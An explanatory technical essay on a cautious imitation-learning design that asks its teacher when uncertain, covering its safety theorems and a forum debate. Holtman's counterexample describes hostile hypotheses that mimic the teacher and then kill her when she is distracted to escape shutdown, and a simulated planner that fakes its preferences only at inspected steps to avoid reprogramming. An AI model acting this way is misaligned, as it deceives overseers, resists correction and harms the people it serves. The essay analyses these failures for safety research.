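The truth can lose weight if the teacher happens to make a run of choices that were unlikely under her own policy. But the reciprocal of its weight never rises on average, like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. In such a game, a gambler who starts with $10 has at most a 10/100 chance of reaching $100. With w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the reciprocal starts at 10 and must reach 100 before the truth can leave the top set, so the truth has at most a 0.1 chance of leaving.

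The risk disappears if the teacher never varies and α is no larger than w. A hypothesis that gives probability 1 to everything she does can only gain weight relative to the others, so it never leaves the top set. The agent in the travel agency does vary, and α/w there is about 5 in a billion if all hypotheses start with equal weight.

**Theorem 3: the imitator converges to the teacher.** The imitator's error at each step is the sum, over all actions a, of the absolute difference between i(a) and the teacher's probability of a. Given E, and with α < w, the expected sum of the cubed errors over all steps is at most s/(1 − α/w).

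This follows from the other two. As long as the truth is in the top set, i(a) never exceeds the teacher's probability of taking action a, so the differences between the two all have the same sign and add up to θ.

**Theorem 4: whole histories stay similar.** This theorem compares the first t steps with the imitator running and the first t steps with the teacher always acting. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of a history, with the average taken over histories that the imitator produces. Given E, fairness and α < w, it is at most

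s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w)

The bound grows more slowly than t, so the divergence per step goes to zero. The divergence would be infinite if the imitator could cause an event with probability zero under the teacher, so a finite bound rules this out. The teacher may still cause events that the imitator never would.

**Theorem 5: unlikely events stay unlikely.** Let B be any set of histories of length t, such as those that contain some disaster, and let p be its probability if the teacher acts throughout. Given fairness, the probability that the imitator's history is in B and the truth has never left the top set is at most

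t²s / [ln(t²s / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + ∛(t²s/p) / 3)]³

As p goes to zero, so does the bound, though very slowly.

Earlier theories of imitation measured mistakes by a loss with a fixed maximum, which Cohen and colleagues argue fails to capture how people treat devastating events. People tolerate one-in-ten accidents, but they work to keep truly devastating events below even 1%. An event whose probability rises from one in a billion to 1% should therefore cause much more concern than one whose probability rises from 1% to 2%, although the second increase is slightly larger. A teacher who never does a certain thing may have an arbitrarily good reason, and Theorem 5 uses this without requiring the reason to be known.

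### The probability of killing the teacher

This subsection extends the argument of Cohen and colleagues, using inequalities from their proof. They do not themselves apply Theorem 5 to the death of the teacher.

Let d(a) be the teacher's true probability of taking action a after the present history. While her true policy is in the top set, i(a) is the minimum of a list that includes d(a), so i(a) ≤ d(a). The action can also occur because the imitator asked and she chose it, which has probability θ × d(a). Together:

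P(a) = i(a) + θ × d(a) ≤ (1 + θ) × d(a)

If she would never take the action, d(a) is zero and so is P(a). In the plant, the program therefore never opens the valve as long as the truth is in the top set, however much weight the other hypotheses have. This protection applies from the first night, before the program has learned anything about her, and when α is 0.01, a weight of 1% on the truth is enough. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), a follow-up by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, relies on the same inequality, i(a) ≤ d(a). They write that other agents also ask for help when uncertain, but that this imitator is the only one proven to satisfy the inequality with high probability.

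A real technician might open the valve by mistake. Suppose the probability is at most one in a billion at any alarm, whatever has happened before. Since θ is at most 1, the probability that the valve opens at a given alarm is at most two in a billion while the truth is in the top set. Over 100 alarms, this adds up to at most two in ten million. If she had handled the alarms herself, the upper limit would have been one in ten million, so the program at most doubles it.

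Both results require the teacher's policy to rule out, or nearly rule out, the dangerous action in every situation the program gets into. Neither requires fairness, because how the plant responds to the valve doesn't matter if the valve never opens.

Some deaths result from a series of actions, none of which is fatal alone. Suppose the technician raises or lowers a pressure setting each night with equal probability, and a hundred increases in a row would burst a pipe. A hostile hypothesis could give 0.6 to "raise" and 0.4 to "lower". The minimum probabilities are then 0.5 and 0.4, so the imitator asks her with probability θ = 0.1. Her answers add 0.05 to each, and the setting now goes up with probability 0.55. In the forum discussion, Cohen describes this as the best such a hypothesis can do when any open disagreement would trigger a query. It can lower the probability of a permitted action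 it disfavours, and some of that probability then moves to another permitted action.

For events of this kind we need to compare whole histories. A history's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its actions and observations. If the environment responds in the same way whoever acted, the observation terms cancel when we divide the probability of a history under the imitator by its probability under the teacher. This leaves

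ratio ≤ (1 + θ₁) × (1 + θ₂) × … × (1 + θₜ) ≤ e^(θ₁ + … + θₜ)

With θ = 0.1 for 100 nights, the ratio is at most 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. A hundred increases in a row had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so multiplying by 14,000 raises it only to about 10⁻²⁶. The hostile hypothesis would also lose weight each time she answered, and θ would fall when that hypothesis left the top set.

If she would have had no chance of dying while running the plant alone, the ratio leaves that chance at zero. If ammonia pipes sometimes burst no matter what anyone does, p includes that risk, so the ratio applies to it too.

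The argument needs to hold only until the teacher dies. Every query before then goes to a living teacher, so it does not matter whether a query after her death would return silence, a null action or an intruder's command.

### Fairness

The fairness assumption requires that the plant's response not depend on who chose the current action or any earlier one, and that the technician's choices not depend on who chose earlier actions. Cohen and colleagues argue that without fairness, the purpose of imitation is unclear.

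The plant could easily fail either condition. If the technician checks the gas sensors less often after a run of nights on which the program made the settings, her behaviour depends on the record. The environment can also be unfair. One commenter on the forum post pointed out that "user takes action a" and "AI takes action a" are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference. For example, the technician turns the valve by hand and hears it hiss, while the program opens it fully in a tenth of a second. The observation terms then no longer cancel, and the bound on the ratio fails for events that build up over a history, although the inequality for a single action still holds.

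Another comment on the post points out that a hypothesis could do harm through the physical side effects of running it on a computer, without influencing the imitator's choice of action. None of the theorems cover this danger because it lies outside the formal model.

The model also assumes that the teacher's action arrives in the same step as the query, however urgent the situation. If the pressure needs a response within five seconds and the technician takes a minute to reach the panel, ringing the bell may itself be dangerous. One commenter sketched a related algorithm that assumed asking can't make safe behaviour unsafe, and added that this assumption "can and should be questioned".

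### The size of the bounds

The inequality for a single action is strong, but the theorems' bounds are very weak. The table uses two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.01 and t = 100, which gives s = 2 × 10⁶ × 252 = 504 million.

| Theorem | Result for these numbers | When it becomes informative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Queries | Summed θ³ is at most 504 million | After 504 million steps |
| 2. Truth in the top set | Probability at least 0.9 | At once |
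| 3. Convergence | Summed cubed error is at most 560 million | After 560 million steps |
| 4. Whole histories | KL divergence is at most about 21,000 | After about 2 billion steps |
| 5. Unlikely events | Below 1 only if p is under about 10⁻⁷⁴⁴⁶ | After about 1.5 billion steps |

The last column compares each limit with the one that follows from θ being at most 1. For example, θ³ summed over 100 steps can't exceed 100, so a limit of 504 million adds nothing. That limit only becomes useful after 504 million steps, which take about 960 years at one step per minute.

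The value for Theorem 5 is easy to check. Cohen and colleagues' proof contains a slightly sharper form of the bound, and solving it for p shows that the bound is below 1 only when

p < e^(−∛(t²s))

Here t²s = 10,000 × 504 million = 5.04 × 10¹², and its cube root is about 17,145. Dividing by ln 10 ≈ 2.303 gives 7,446, so p must be below about 10⁻⁷⁴⁴⁶. The theorem's stated form gives the same figure to this accuracy. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, p would have to be below about 10⁻⁷⁴⁴⁶⁴.

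No engineer could show that a technician's own risk of death over 100 steps was that small. Even if it were one in a billion, which would be excellent for any workplace, Theorem 5 would allow the program to kill her with certainty. A lower risk would help only if it were too small to measure. Starting with more knowledge doesn't make the bound useful either. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the teacher choose the first N actions, so that the posterior at that point serves as a new and usually much larger w. With w = 0.9 and α = 0.09, which keeps the probability in Theorem 2 at 0.9, p would still have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁴³.

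Over 100 steps, the ratio from the previous subsection gives a much tighter limit than Theorem 5. Each factor is at most 2, so the product is at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Even if the program rang the bell with near certainty at every step, p would only have to be below about 10⁻³⁰ for the limit on the probability to be below 1. The "1.5 billion steps" in the table is where Theorem 5 becomes tighter than this cruder limit.

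The loss comes from an averaging step in the proof. Theorem 1 limits the summed θ³ on average over all runs, but Theorem 5 is about the runs in which the disaster happens. The proof has to allow for almost all of the querying falling in those runs, and the rarer the disaster, the more concentrated the querying could be. Cohen and colleagues therefore do not give a simple limit on the ratio between the two probabilities.

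Even the ratio is a poor guide to what usually happens. In the travel agency, the expected sum of θ over a run equals the expected number of queries, about 487. In theory, a history could therefore be e⁴⁸⁷, or about 10²¹¹, times more likely under the imitator than under the agent. No client left in 20 runs, but that can't rule out a rare disaster, and the experiment had no hypotheses designed to cause one.

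None of this affects an action that the teacher would never take. The imitator gives such an action a probability of exactly zero while the truth is in the top set, because it takes a minimum over that set, and this doesn't depend on Theorem 1 or any average. The remaining risk is that the truth leaves the top set. By Theorem 2, with these numbers, that risk is at most 0.1 for a teacher whose choices vary and zero for one whose choices don't. A smaller α therefore makes the teacher safer from the valve, though it worsens the bound in Theorem 5 because s grows with α⁻³. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but w is unknown in practice and they have no general way to estimate it.

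Nobody has shown whether the bound is loose because of the algorithm or only because of the proof. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked for a more useful guarantee, that the probability of catastrophe would be at most (1 + ε) times the teacher's own, for some small ε. He expected the number of queries to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. Cohen thought the approach could achieve this but had not proved it. He was 75% confident that the bound was loose because of the proof technique.

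## When does that guarantee fail, and what does the learner conclude after the teacher dies?

The imitator protects its teacher only if her true policy is in the top set when a dangerous action comes up. In 2021, Holtman, an independent AI safety researcher, described a case in which her policy is missing from that set and the learner kills her without asking her anything first. He described it in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, replying to the post's claim that the design limits what a hypothesis with its own goal could accomplish.

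### The thought experiment

Each of Holtman's hypotheses contains a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a world model, which predicts what will follow from any action. The hypotheses share one world model and differ only in their reward functions, one of which is the teacher's own. At every step, each hypothesis searches the possible futures for the action with the highest expected reward, with later rewards counting for less, and predicts with probability 1 that the teacher will take that action. The search assumes that the same hypothesis will also control every later action.

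The teacher works alone with the learner and will smash it with a hammer if it starts to misbehave. The shared world model includes the hammer and can predict which action she expects at each step. A smashed learner can't earn any more reward, so for now the best action under every reward function is the one she expects. The hostile hypotheses therefore make the same predictions as the true one.

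The world model also predicts that she will be distracted at some step t, and that the learner could then kill her with a single action before she could reach the hammer. Other people would have no proof of what had happened, so the learner would survive. At step t, every hypothesis except the true one assigns probability 1 to the fatal action. From the next step on, their predictions differ, because each reward function now favours different behaviour.

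In the cold-storage plant, the hammer could be a switch that cuts the program's power, and step t could be a night when the technician is on the phone with her back to the panel. Each hostile hypothesis then predicts that she is about to open the relief valve. The imitator treats this prediction as a fact about how she works, so it opens the valve in her place.

In this strict version, the bell has never rung before that night. At every step, all the hypotheses have assigned probability 1 to the same action, so the query probability has always been zero and the weights have not changed from their initial values.

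### Why different goals lead to the same action

Suppose one possible reward function counts pallets of frozen food, another counts money saved on electricity, and a third counts the hours each compressor runs without repair. A program free to pursue any of these would run the plant differently for each. But the technician can overrule the program in every case, so killing her raises the expected score under all three hypotheses.

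Earlier in the discussion, Cohen had argued that hostile hypotheses with different goals would all make well-timed false predictions, but that these predictions would have to differ to have different effects, and the differences would trigger a query. In Holtman's example, the same false prediction serves every goal, so the hypotheses don't disagree at the step where the imitator needs them to.

The timing has to match as well. If an attack is certain to fail before step t and certain to succeed at t, no planner that discounts later rewards gains by waiting past t. But if the chance of success rises gradually over several months, a patient planner may wait while an impatient one acts.

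In a simulation that Holtman coded, when a planner stops pretending to prefer electric cars can depend on the inspection schedule. The planner runs a car factory for 25 steps and scores 1 for each petrol car and 0 for each electric one. An overseer inspects some or all steps and reprograms the planner to prefer electric cars if it finds a petrol car. With an inspection at every tenth step, the planner makes electric cars at the two inspected steps and petrol cars at the other 23. With an inspection at every step, it makes a petrol car immediately and accepts the reprogramming, since pretending would gain it nothing. Under several schedules in between, it stops pretending at the last inspection, when being reprogrammed would lose it few points.

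Holtman's counterexample works only if every hypothesis in the top set selects the valve on the same night. If even one selects waiting another night, it assigns the valve probability 0, and the bell rings. Suppose the top set has 10,000 hostile hypotheses, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of selecting another night or another method. The chance that they all select the valve that night is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Holtman's hypotheses aren't independent, because they share a world model, and the example depends heavily on that shared model.

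It also depends on each hostile hypothesis planning as if it will control the learner after the teacher dies, which is a mistake because thousands of others in the top set have equal weight. Another commenter suggested that a hostile hypothesis might still prefer a takeover by a random rival to certain defeat. Cohen thought this would be much less common, because the hypothesis would probably value a world shaped by a rival's goal as little as one shaped by humans. A world model that can foresee the technician's phone call should arguably also foresee how the imitator chooses its actions. A hypothesis that did would expect no control after the teacher's death and would have much less reason to predict the fatal action.

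### Two values of α

Holtman later added numbers to the example. It has 10¹⁰ hypotheses with equal prior weights, so the true one starts with w = 10⁻¹⁰. The weights are still equal at step t, so the top set includes up to 1/α hypotheses.

If α is 10⁻⁴, the top set contains 10,000 hypotheses. The algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily. If it does so at random, the set includes the true hypothesis with probability 10⁴/10¹⁰, or one in a million. The lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to opening the valve is therefore almost always 1, so the query probability θ is 0 and the program opens the valve.

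If α is 10⁻¹¹, the limit is higher than the number of hypotheses, so all of them are included. (Holtman's comment gives α as 10¹¹, but that must be a misprint, because he also says it is below 1/10¹⁰.) The true hypothesis gives the valve probability 0, and the others give probability 0 to everything else. Every minimum is therefore 0, θ is 1, and the bell rings while the technician is still alive. She shuts down the compressor. All the hostile hypotheses had given that action probability 0, so this one answer eliminates them all.

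| α | Hypotheses in the top set | Chance that the truth is included | Lower limit from Theorem 2 | Ceiling on summed θ³ from Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | None | 5 × 10²³ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 0.1 | None | 5 × 10³⁸ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 1 | 0 | 5 × 10⁴¹ |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 10¹⁰ | 1 | 0.9 | 5 × 10⁴⁴ |

None of this contradicts Theorem 2, which gives 1 − α/w as a lower bound on the probability that the truth stays in the top set. For α = 10⁻⁴, the bound is 1 − 10⁶, or −999,999, and a negative bound guarantees nothing. Theorems 3 and 4 require α to be below w, and Theorem 5 covers only disasters that happen while the truth has never left the top set. Cohen and colleagues recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below w, but here it is six orders of magnitude above.

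The hammer also violates the fairness assumption. If the technician would cut the program's power when it opens the valve, but not when she opens it, the consequences of the action depend on who took it. Theorems 4 and 5 therefore don't apply to this plant, even with a small α. Her safety in the second case follows from the inequality for single actions, which doesn't need fairness.

Holtman accepted that the design provably solves certain versions of the problem when α is below 1/10¹⁰. He attributed much of the result to the rule for forming the top set. He had said from the start that his example was a limit case and that it didn't change his opinion of how safe the approach might be in practice.

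### What else could keep the truth in the top set

More demonstrations would not have helped. Letting the teacher choose the first N actions usually raises the weight of the truth, but Cohen and colleagues mention one exception, which is when most hypotheses behave extremely similarly during those steps. Holtman's example is the most extreme case of this, so the truth would still have a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ after a million demonstrations.

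For the same reason, the true policy does not become likely to drop out of the top set over time. Holtman first thought the falling number of queries suggested that it would. Cohen replied that queries become rare but stay well timed, and that a small enough α makes the probability of the true policy ever leaving the set arbitrarily low.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had described a similar danger earlier in the discussion. In his scenario, hostile hypotheses make the same predictions as the true one until they have displaced it from the top set, then all diverge from it at once. Cohen answered that this never happens if α is low enough and happens soon if α is too high. His answer makes sense because each of the teacher's choices multiplies the weights of the true hypothesis and its perfect copies by the same factor. The copies therefore can't gain on the true hypothesis,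 and α and the prior determine from the start whether they exclude it from the top set.

The prior can protect the teacher without a tiny α. The top set excludes the truth only if the hypotheses ranked above it have more than 1/α − 1 times its weight in total (9,999 times for α = 10⁻⁴). Hypotheses ranked below the truth don't count, however many there are. If the truth had started with 1% more weight than each of its rivals, it would have ranked first, and the bell would have rung at step t even with α = 10⁻⁴.

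Holtman recognised this alternative but doubted that a prior based on program length would provide it. Many reward functions take fewer bits to write down than the teacher's, so many hostile hypotheses would start with more weight than the true one. Cohen didn't think this was a problem, since hypotheses lose their weight once they make a wrong prediction. Holtman objected that this is safe only with a very low α. With a higher α, acting on the first wrong prediction can kill the teacher before any answer has refuted it.

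Holtman also listed a finite set of hypotheses as a condition for the result. The set must be finite when all the weights are equal, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. But Theorem 2 allows a countably infinite set, and requires only that α be small compared with the true hypothesis's weight.

### The price of a small α

The last row of the table gives a very high ceiling on querying. With two possible actions, Theorem 1 limits the summed θ³ to

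2 × (10¹¹)³ × (24 × 10¹⁰ + 12) ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁴

At one step per minute, this limit would tell us nothing for about 10³⁹ years.

Holtman's example actually requires only one query. Even if the hostile hypotheses made their false predictions at different times, each query would eliminate at least one of them, because every hypothesis here gives its chosen action probability 1, so the total could never exceed 10¹⁰. Theorem 1's bound is much weaker because it must also cover teachers and hypotheses that randomise, and one answer rarely rules out a randomising hypothesis completely. But even 10¹⁰ queries would be far too many for a technician, who would need about 19,000 years to answer them at one a minute without a break.

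A small α also requires more computation at each step. To find the minimum probabilities, the program must run ten billion planners instead of ten thousand, and each planner searches through possible futures. Holtman considered the larger values of α because an engineer might want the system to learn faster, though he could imagine cases where a value below 1/10¹⁰ would still allow reasonably fast learning.

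### The posterior after the death

Suppose α is 10⁻⁴, the true hypothesis is missing from the top set, and the program opens the valve, killing the technician. The log records this as the program's own action, so the posterior rule skips it. Each of the 10¹⁰ hypotheses, including the true one, keeps the weight it had before the death.

On the next night, the hypotheses in the top set disagree, and the bell rings. Holtman assumes that a query to a dead teacher returns the null action, which means doing nothing, and the log records this as the teacher's choice. This eliminates every hypothesis that gave the null action a probability of 0.

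Suppose the plant has ten possible actions, including null, and the hostile hypotheses spread their predictions evenly over them each night. Each null answer then leaves about a tenth of the hostile hypotheses. After six answers, about 10,000 hypotheses remain, so they all fit into the top set. This includes the true policy, which was missing on the night when it could have saved her. After ten or eleven answers, the true policy is usually the only hypothesis left. From then on, the program predicts null with certainty, does nothing and stops ringing the bell.

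Holtman calls this a possible silver lining, because a learner that has killed its teacher will at least stop acting. In the plant, though, a learner that does nothing also leaves the valve open.

Even this outcome depends on which hypotheses the program has. If more than 10,000 hostile ones predicted null for a hundred nights and then all predicted the same new harmful action, they could keep the true hypothesis out of the top set and cause a second disaster. If no hypothesis predicted null for as long as the dead channel returned it, realizability would fail. The null answers might then eliminate every hypothesis, leaving the posterior undefined, or eliminate all but one hostile hypothesis, which would then determine the program's actions.

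If the channel went silent, the program would receive no answers that could eliminate hypotheses. The remaining hypotheses would still conflict, so the program would ring the bell every night without ever receiving an instruction. Theorem 1 does not rule this out, because it assumes that every query returns an action.

With null answers, the program does converge to the teacher's policy. On the fatal night, it gives the valve a probability of 1 and the compressor 0, while she would have given the valve 0 and the compressor 1. The error is 2, and its cube is 8. Each of the next ten nights has an error of 1, because the program takes no action by itself while the dead teacher's policy gives null a probability of 1. All later errors are 0. The cubed errors sum to 18, which is finite, as convergence requires.

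Theorem 3 does not guarantee this result, because α is larger than w and the truth has been outside the top set. But the run still has the property the theorem describes. Killing the technician adds less to the sum of cubed errors than the ten nights of unanswered bells that follow.

### Did the teacher choose to die?

In Holtman's version, the teacher makes paperclips, and the imitator kills her and then does nothing. The paper proves that the imitator's behaviour approaches the true policy, so making paperclips as she did must have been a wrong guess at that policy. He concludes that the true policy must be one in which the teacher "always intended to get themselves killed", which he calls a somewhat unusual solution.

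The data don't support this, because a policy can prescribe work while the technician is alive and the null action after she dies, without ever prescribing the step that kills her. The table compares three policies, using made-up prior weights.

| Policy | Choice on the fatal night | Choice after her death | Prior weight | Weight after null answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on, even after death | Shut down the compressor | Shut down the compressor | 0.6 | 0 |
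| Works while alive, null once dead | Shut down the compressor | Null | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Gets herself killed, then null | Open the valve | Null | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The first null answer eliminates the first policy. The other two assign the same probability to everything the log records as her choice, and differ only about the fatal night, when the program acted without asking her. However many null answers follow, the second policy therefore keeps its initial three-to-one advantage over the third, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the program still predicts that she would probably have shut down the compressor.

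Holtman's conclusion would follow if the program counted its own action as the teacher's. The policy "works while alive, null once dead" gave the valve a probability of 0 that night, so it would also be eliminated, and only the suicidal policy would remain. Counting its own action this way is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, and the posterior rule prevents it.

Convergence doesn't imply Holtman's conclusion either, since it allows a large error on any one night, including the one on which she died.

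He is right that the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. An engineer who wants a learner to run the plant as the technician did probably has the first policy in mind, at least if the technician's work is meant to continue without her. The null answers eliminate that policy, although they are not evidence of how she would have wanted the plant run. Convergence compares the program with the teacher's policy only in situations that actually occur. It doesn't show whether she would have chosen the step from a living technician to a dead one. The inequality for single actions covers that step, but only while the truth is in the top set.

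### What Cohen left unanswered

Cohen called the thought experiment "perfectly reasonable" and confirmed that the program would ask the teacher instead of killing her if her true policy was still in the top set. His reply about rare but well-timed queries and the option of a smaller α answer the original example, but they don't give an engineer a value for α in a plant where nobody knows the true policy's prior weight. Holtman wrote that he was still unsure how low Cohen thought α needed to go, and Cohen didn't reply on that point in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

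Cohen also did not respond to the argument about what the learner infers after the teacher dies, though he answered a separate question from Holtman about the wording under one of the paper's equations.

Holtman's most general point also went without a reply. The mathematics treats the teacher's policy as fixed, but Holtman notes that her behaviour can depend on how the learner is built. Her policy always included an entry for the case in which she is dead. A different learner might never have triggered that entry, but with this learner it determines every answer after her death. Holtman suggested causal models as a better way to study how the two policies affect each other.

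## How many hypotheses would turn on the teacher, and what does it cost to catch them?

How often the agent has to ask the teacher for help depends on the total weight of the hostile hypotheses and on whether they make their false predictions at the same time, as in Holtman's example, or at different times. Researchers debated both points in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

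### Inner alignment without a neural network

Training a model means searching a huge space of candidate programs for one that scores well on a measure engineers have chosen. Some of the candidates may themselves be planners, which search for actions that serve a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls such a candidate a mesa-optimizer, and *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) restates the definition. The inner alignment problem is that the candidate's goal may differ from the measure used to select it.

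An ideal Bayesian learner has no neural network to train, but Bayes' rule, like training, selects among candidates, and it adjusts their weights only by how well they predict. A candidate that contains a planner, which predicts the technician accurately in order to keep its weight, therefore does as well as one that simply describes her, until the night its prediction differs from what she would do.

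Hubinger at first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away, because he took the Bayesian learner to represent the trained model, and nobody can guarantee that training will produce a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which could select the wrong model of the teacher. It might select one that simulates an alien civilisation whose members predict well for a while and then turn on the teacher. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called Hubinger's objection "completely unfair". She argued that the problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, and that the lack of a good mathematical theory of deep learning is a separate and broader problem.

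Hubinger then said he had misread the set-up, and later said he was much more excited about the research. He still thought most of the danger came from how gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, differs from Bayes' rule. Cohen claimed only a theoretical solution, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

Some of this disagreement is about terminology. John Wentworth, in a comment on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, would call a prior that favours hostile hypotheses an outer alignment problem, meaning a failure to specify what we want. Demski preferred to call it an inner alignment problem, but both thought somebody has to fix the prior.

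### Christiano's hard case

Christiano asked how the number of queries depends on w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and gave a case where that number grows like 1/w even for a teacher who never varies.

Suppose the program has 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses about the technician, one true and 999 hostile, and has to make 1,000 decisions. All the hostile hypotheses predict the same fatal action at one decision, but nobody knows which one. At each of the other 999 decisions, a different hostile hypothesis makes a false prediction while the remaining 998 predict correctly.

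At every decision, the program sees one hypothesis disagree with all the others. Usually the dissenting hypothesis is hostile, but on the fatal night it is the true one. If the program always followed the majority, it would be wrong only once in 1,000 decisions, but that error would kill the technician, so it has to ask her every time.

Cohen accepted the conclusion, though he noted that the decisions aren't perfectly symmetrical because each answer eliminates a hypothesis. On the fatal night, the technician's answer eliminates all the remaining hostile hypotheses, and the bell never rings again. If every night is equally likely to be the fatal one, she answers about 500 times on average. That is still proportional to 1/w, and the bound Cohen had proved was worse.

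Christiano thought that w for a model of a human was probably below 2 to the power −10¹⁴. No teacher could answer 2 to the power 10¹⁴ questions. Learning theorists usually hope for a bound that grows with the logarithm of 1/w, and a Bayesian forecaster achieves this if it is allowed to make mistakes. Whenever it follows the weighted majority and is wrong, the outcome rules out hypotheses that held at least half of the weight. With 1,000 hypotheses, it can make at most nine mistakes before only the true one remains, but in the technician's plant the first mistake may be fatal.

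Cohen found the hard case "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world, at least early on. He wrote that if the learner's first observation were a paragraph of his own comment, then of the models that started with more weight than the truth, at least half would have predicted something else. As long as this continues, the truth gains weight quickly. The slow phase begins only when every leading hypothesis can predict the teacher and makes wrong predictions deliberately. By then, Cohen expected the truth's weight to be close to the ratio of honest to hostile weight, which should be far larger than its original prior weight.

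Christiano agreed that the effort needed to catch hostile hypotheses would be logarithmic for a while, but he wanted a theorem for that step because the method's safety would depend on it. He also argued that the fast phase must end if there are any hostile hypotheses.

### Kosoy's rule

Kosoy sketched an algorithm whose cost depends on this ratio. (The symbol ε has had other meanings earlier in this text. Here it is the hostile weight.) She assumed two possible actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that each predict one action with certainty. She also assumed that:

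- the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, so the learner can discard every hypothesis below δ at the start;
- the hostile hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε;
- a learner that used any part of the prior without hostile hypotheses would be safe;
- asking the teacher never makes safe behaviour unsafe.

At each step, let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict action 0, and p₁ the total for action 1. The learner takes action 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts action 1. It takes action 1 under the same conditions with 0 and 1 swapped. Otherwise it asks the teacher.

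Suppose action 0 shuts down the compressor, action 1 opens the relief valve, and ε is 0.05. If the weights are 0.60 for shutting down and 0.40 for the valve, the program shuts down the compressor without ringing the bell. Even if 0.05 of the 0.60 came from hostile hypotheses, the remaining 0.55 would still exceed 0.40. If the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, removing 0.05 from the larger would leave only 0.46. Hostile hypotheses could therefore have changed which action had more weight, so the program rings the bell.

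The number of queries follows from two observations. Let P be the total surviving weight. The program asks only when p₀ and p₁ differ by at most ε, so the side that survives the answer has a weight of at most (P + ε)/2. While P is much larger than ε, each query therefore removes nearly half of it, and after about log₂(1/ε) queries at most 2ε remains. Each surviving hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, so there are at most 2ε/δ of them, and every further query eliminates at least one. The total is at most about

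log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ

Kosoy stated this without exact constants, as roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. In Christiano's hard case, ε is 0.999 and δ is 0.001, so ε/δ is 999 and the formula again allows about one query per decision or more. The improvement comes when most of the weight is on honest hypotheses, because the program can then ignore a small minority that disagrees.

That saving can lead to an accident. Suppose honest but mistaken hypotheses that predict opening the valve hold 0.60 of the weight, and the true hypothesis is among those holding the other 0.40. Kosoy's rule opens the valve without asking. Cohen and colleagues' imitator would have rung the bell, because as long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than that hypothesis does. Kosoy excludes the accident by assuming that honest hypotheses are safe, which she found plausible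 but wanted to justify formally. Elsewhere in the discussion, she pointed out that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one came from a different harmless hypothesis.

Christiano agreed that the algorithm settles how many queries a Bayesian learner needs when the teacher is deterministic. If the teacher is stochastic, a hostile hypothesis can do harm through small shifts in probability, which take longer to detect, and he expected an overhead of about (ε/δ)². Cohen was less sure that extending the result to stochastic teachers would be easy, because a series of probabilities can shrink to zero and still have an infinite sum, which can't happen if each is exactly 0 or 1.

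### The price in bits

In a prior based on program length, each extra bit in the shortest description of a hypothesis halves its weight. If the hostile hypotheses together have 2¹⁰ times the weight of the true hypothesis, the gap is 10 bits. The table shows the order of magnitude of ε/δ for several gaps, ignoring the logarithmic term, and the time the technician would need to answer that many questions at one per minute without a break.

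| Gap | Queries, if she never varies | Time to answer | Queries, if she varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 17 hours | 10⁶ |
| 20 bits | 10⁶ | 2 years | 10¹² |
| 30 bits | 10⁹ | 2,000 years | 10¹⁸ |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁴ years | 10⁶⁰ |

A gap of 10 bits is manageable, but one of 30 is not. Christiano gave a significant probability to the gap being 100 bits or more. He wrote that for models a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective hostile one. That is a difference of one part in ten billion, and it would be strange if the two lengths matched more closely.

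The same ratio also affects how much computation the learner needs. Christiano expected efficient learners to run one hypothesis most of the time. A learner that has to compare hypotheses before each action could need ε/δ times as much computation, so even the manageable 10-bit gap could increase the computation a thousandfold.

Cohen objected to counting in bits because one query eliminates a single hostile hypothesis, however many times more weight it has than the truth. A heavily weighted hypothesis takes many queries to eliminate only if its weight stands for many separate hypotheses. Christiano replied that the weight does stand for many. If one hostile program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there should be around 2¹⁰⁰ hostile programs shorter than the true one, because anyone could pad the first with extra bits, useful or not. Cohen accepted this. But padding that changes nothing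 produces copies that make the same false prediction at the same time, so one answer eliminates them all. It would take around 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) queries only if the variants made their false predictions at different times.

### Is a hostile hypothesis longer than the true one?

Cohen's best guess was instead that hostile hypotheses have longer descriptions than honest ones. A hostile hypothesis has to work out what the teacher would do and also decide when to depart from it. The part that works out what the teacher would do should be an honest hypothesis on its own, with a shorter description.

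If each hostile hypothesis is the true one with a patch attached, such as "on the night of the phone call, open the valve", catching them takes very little. A patch of c bits divides the hypothesis's weight by 2ᶜ. The sum of 2⁻ᶜ over all patches is at most 1 if no patch is the beginning of another (Kraft's inequality, from coding theory). All the patched copies together then have no more weight than the truth, so ε/δ is at most 1. A gap of 100 bits can only come from hostile hypotheses that predict the technician in some shorter way.

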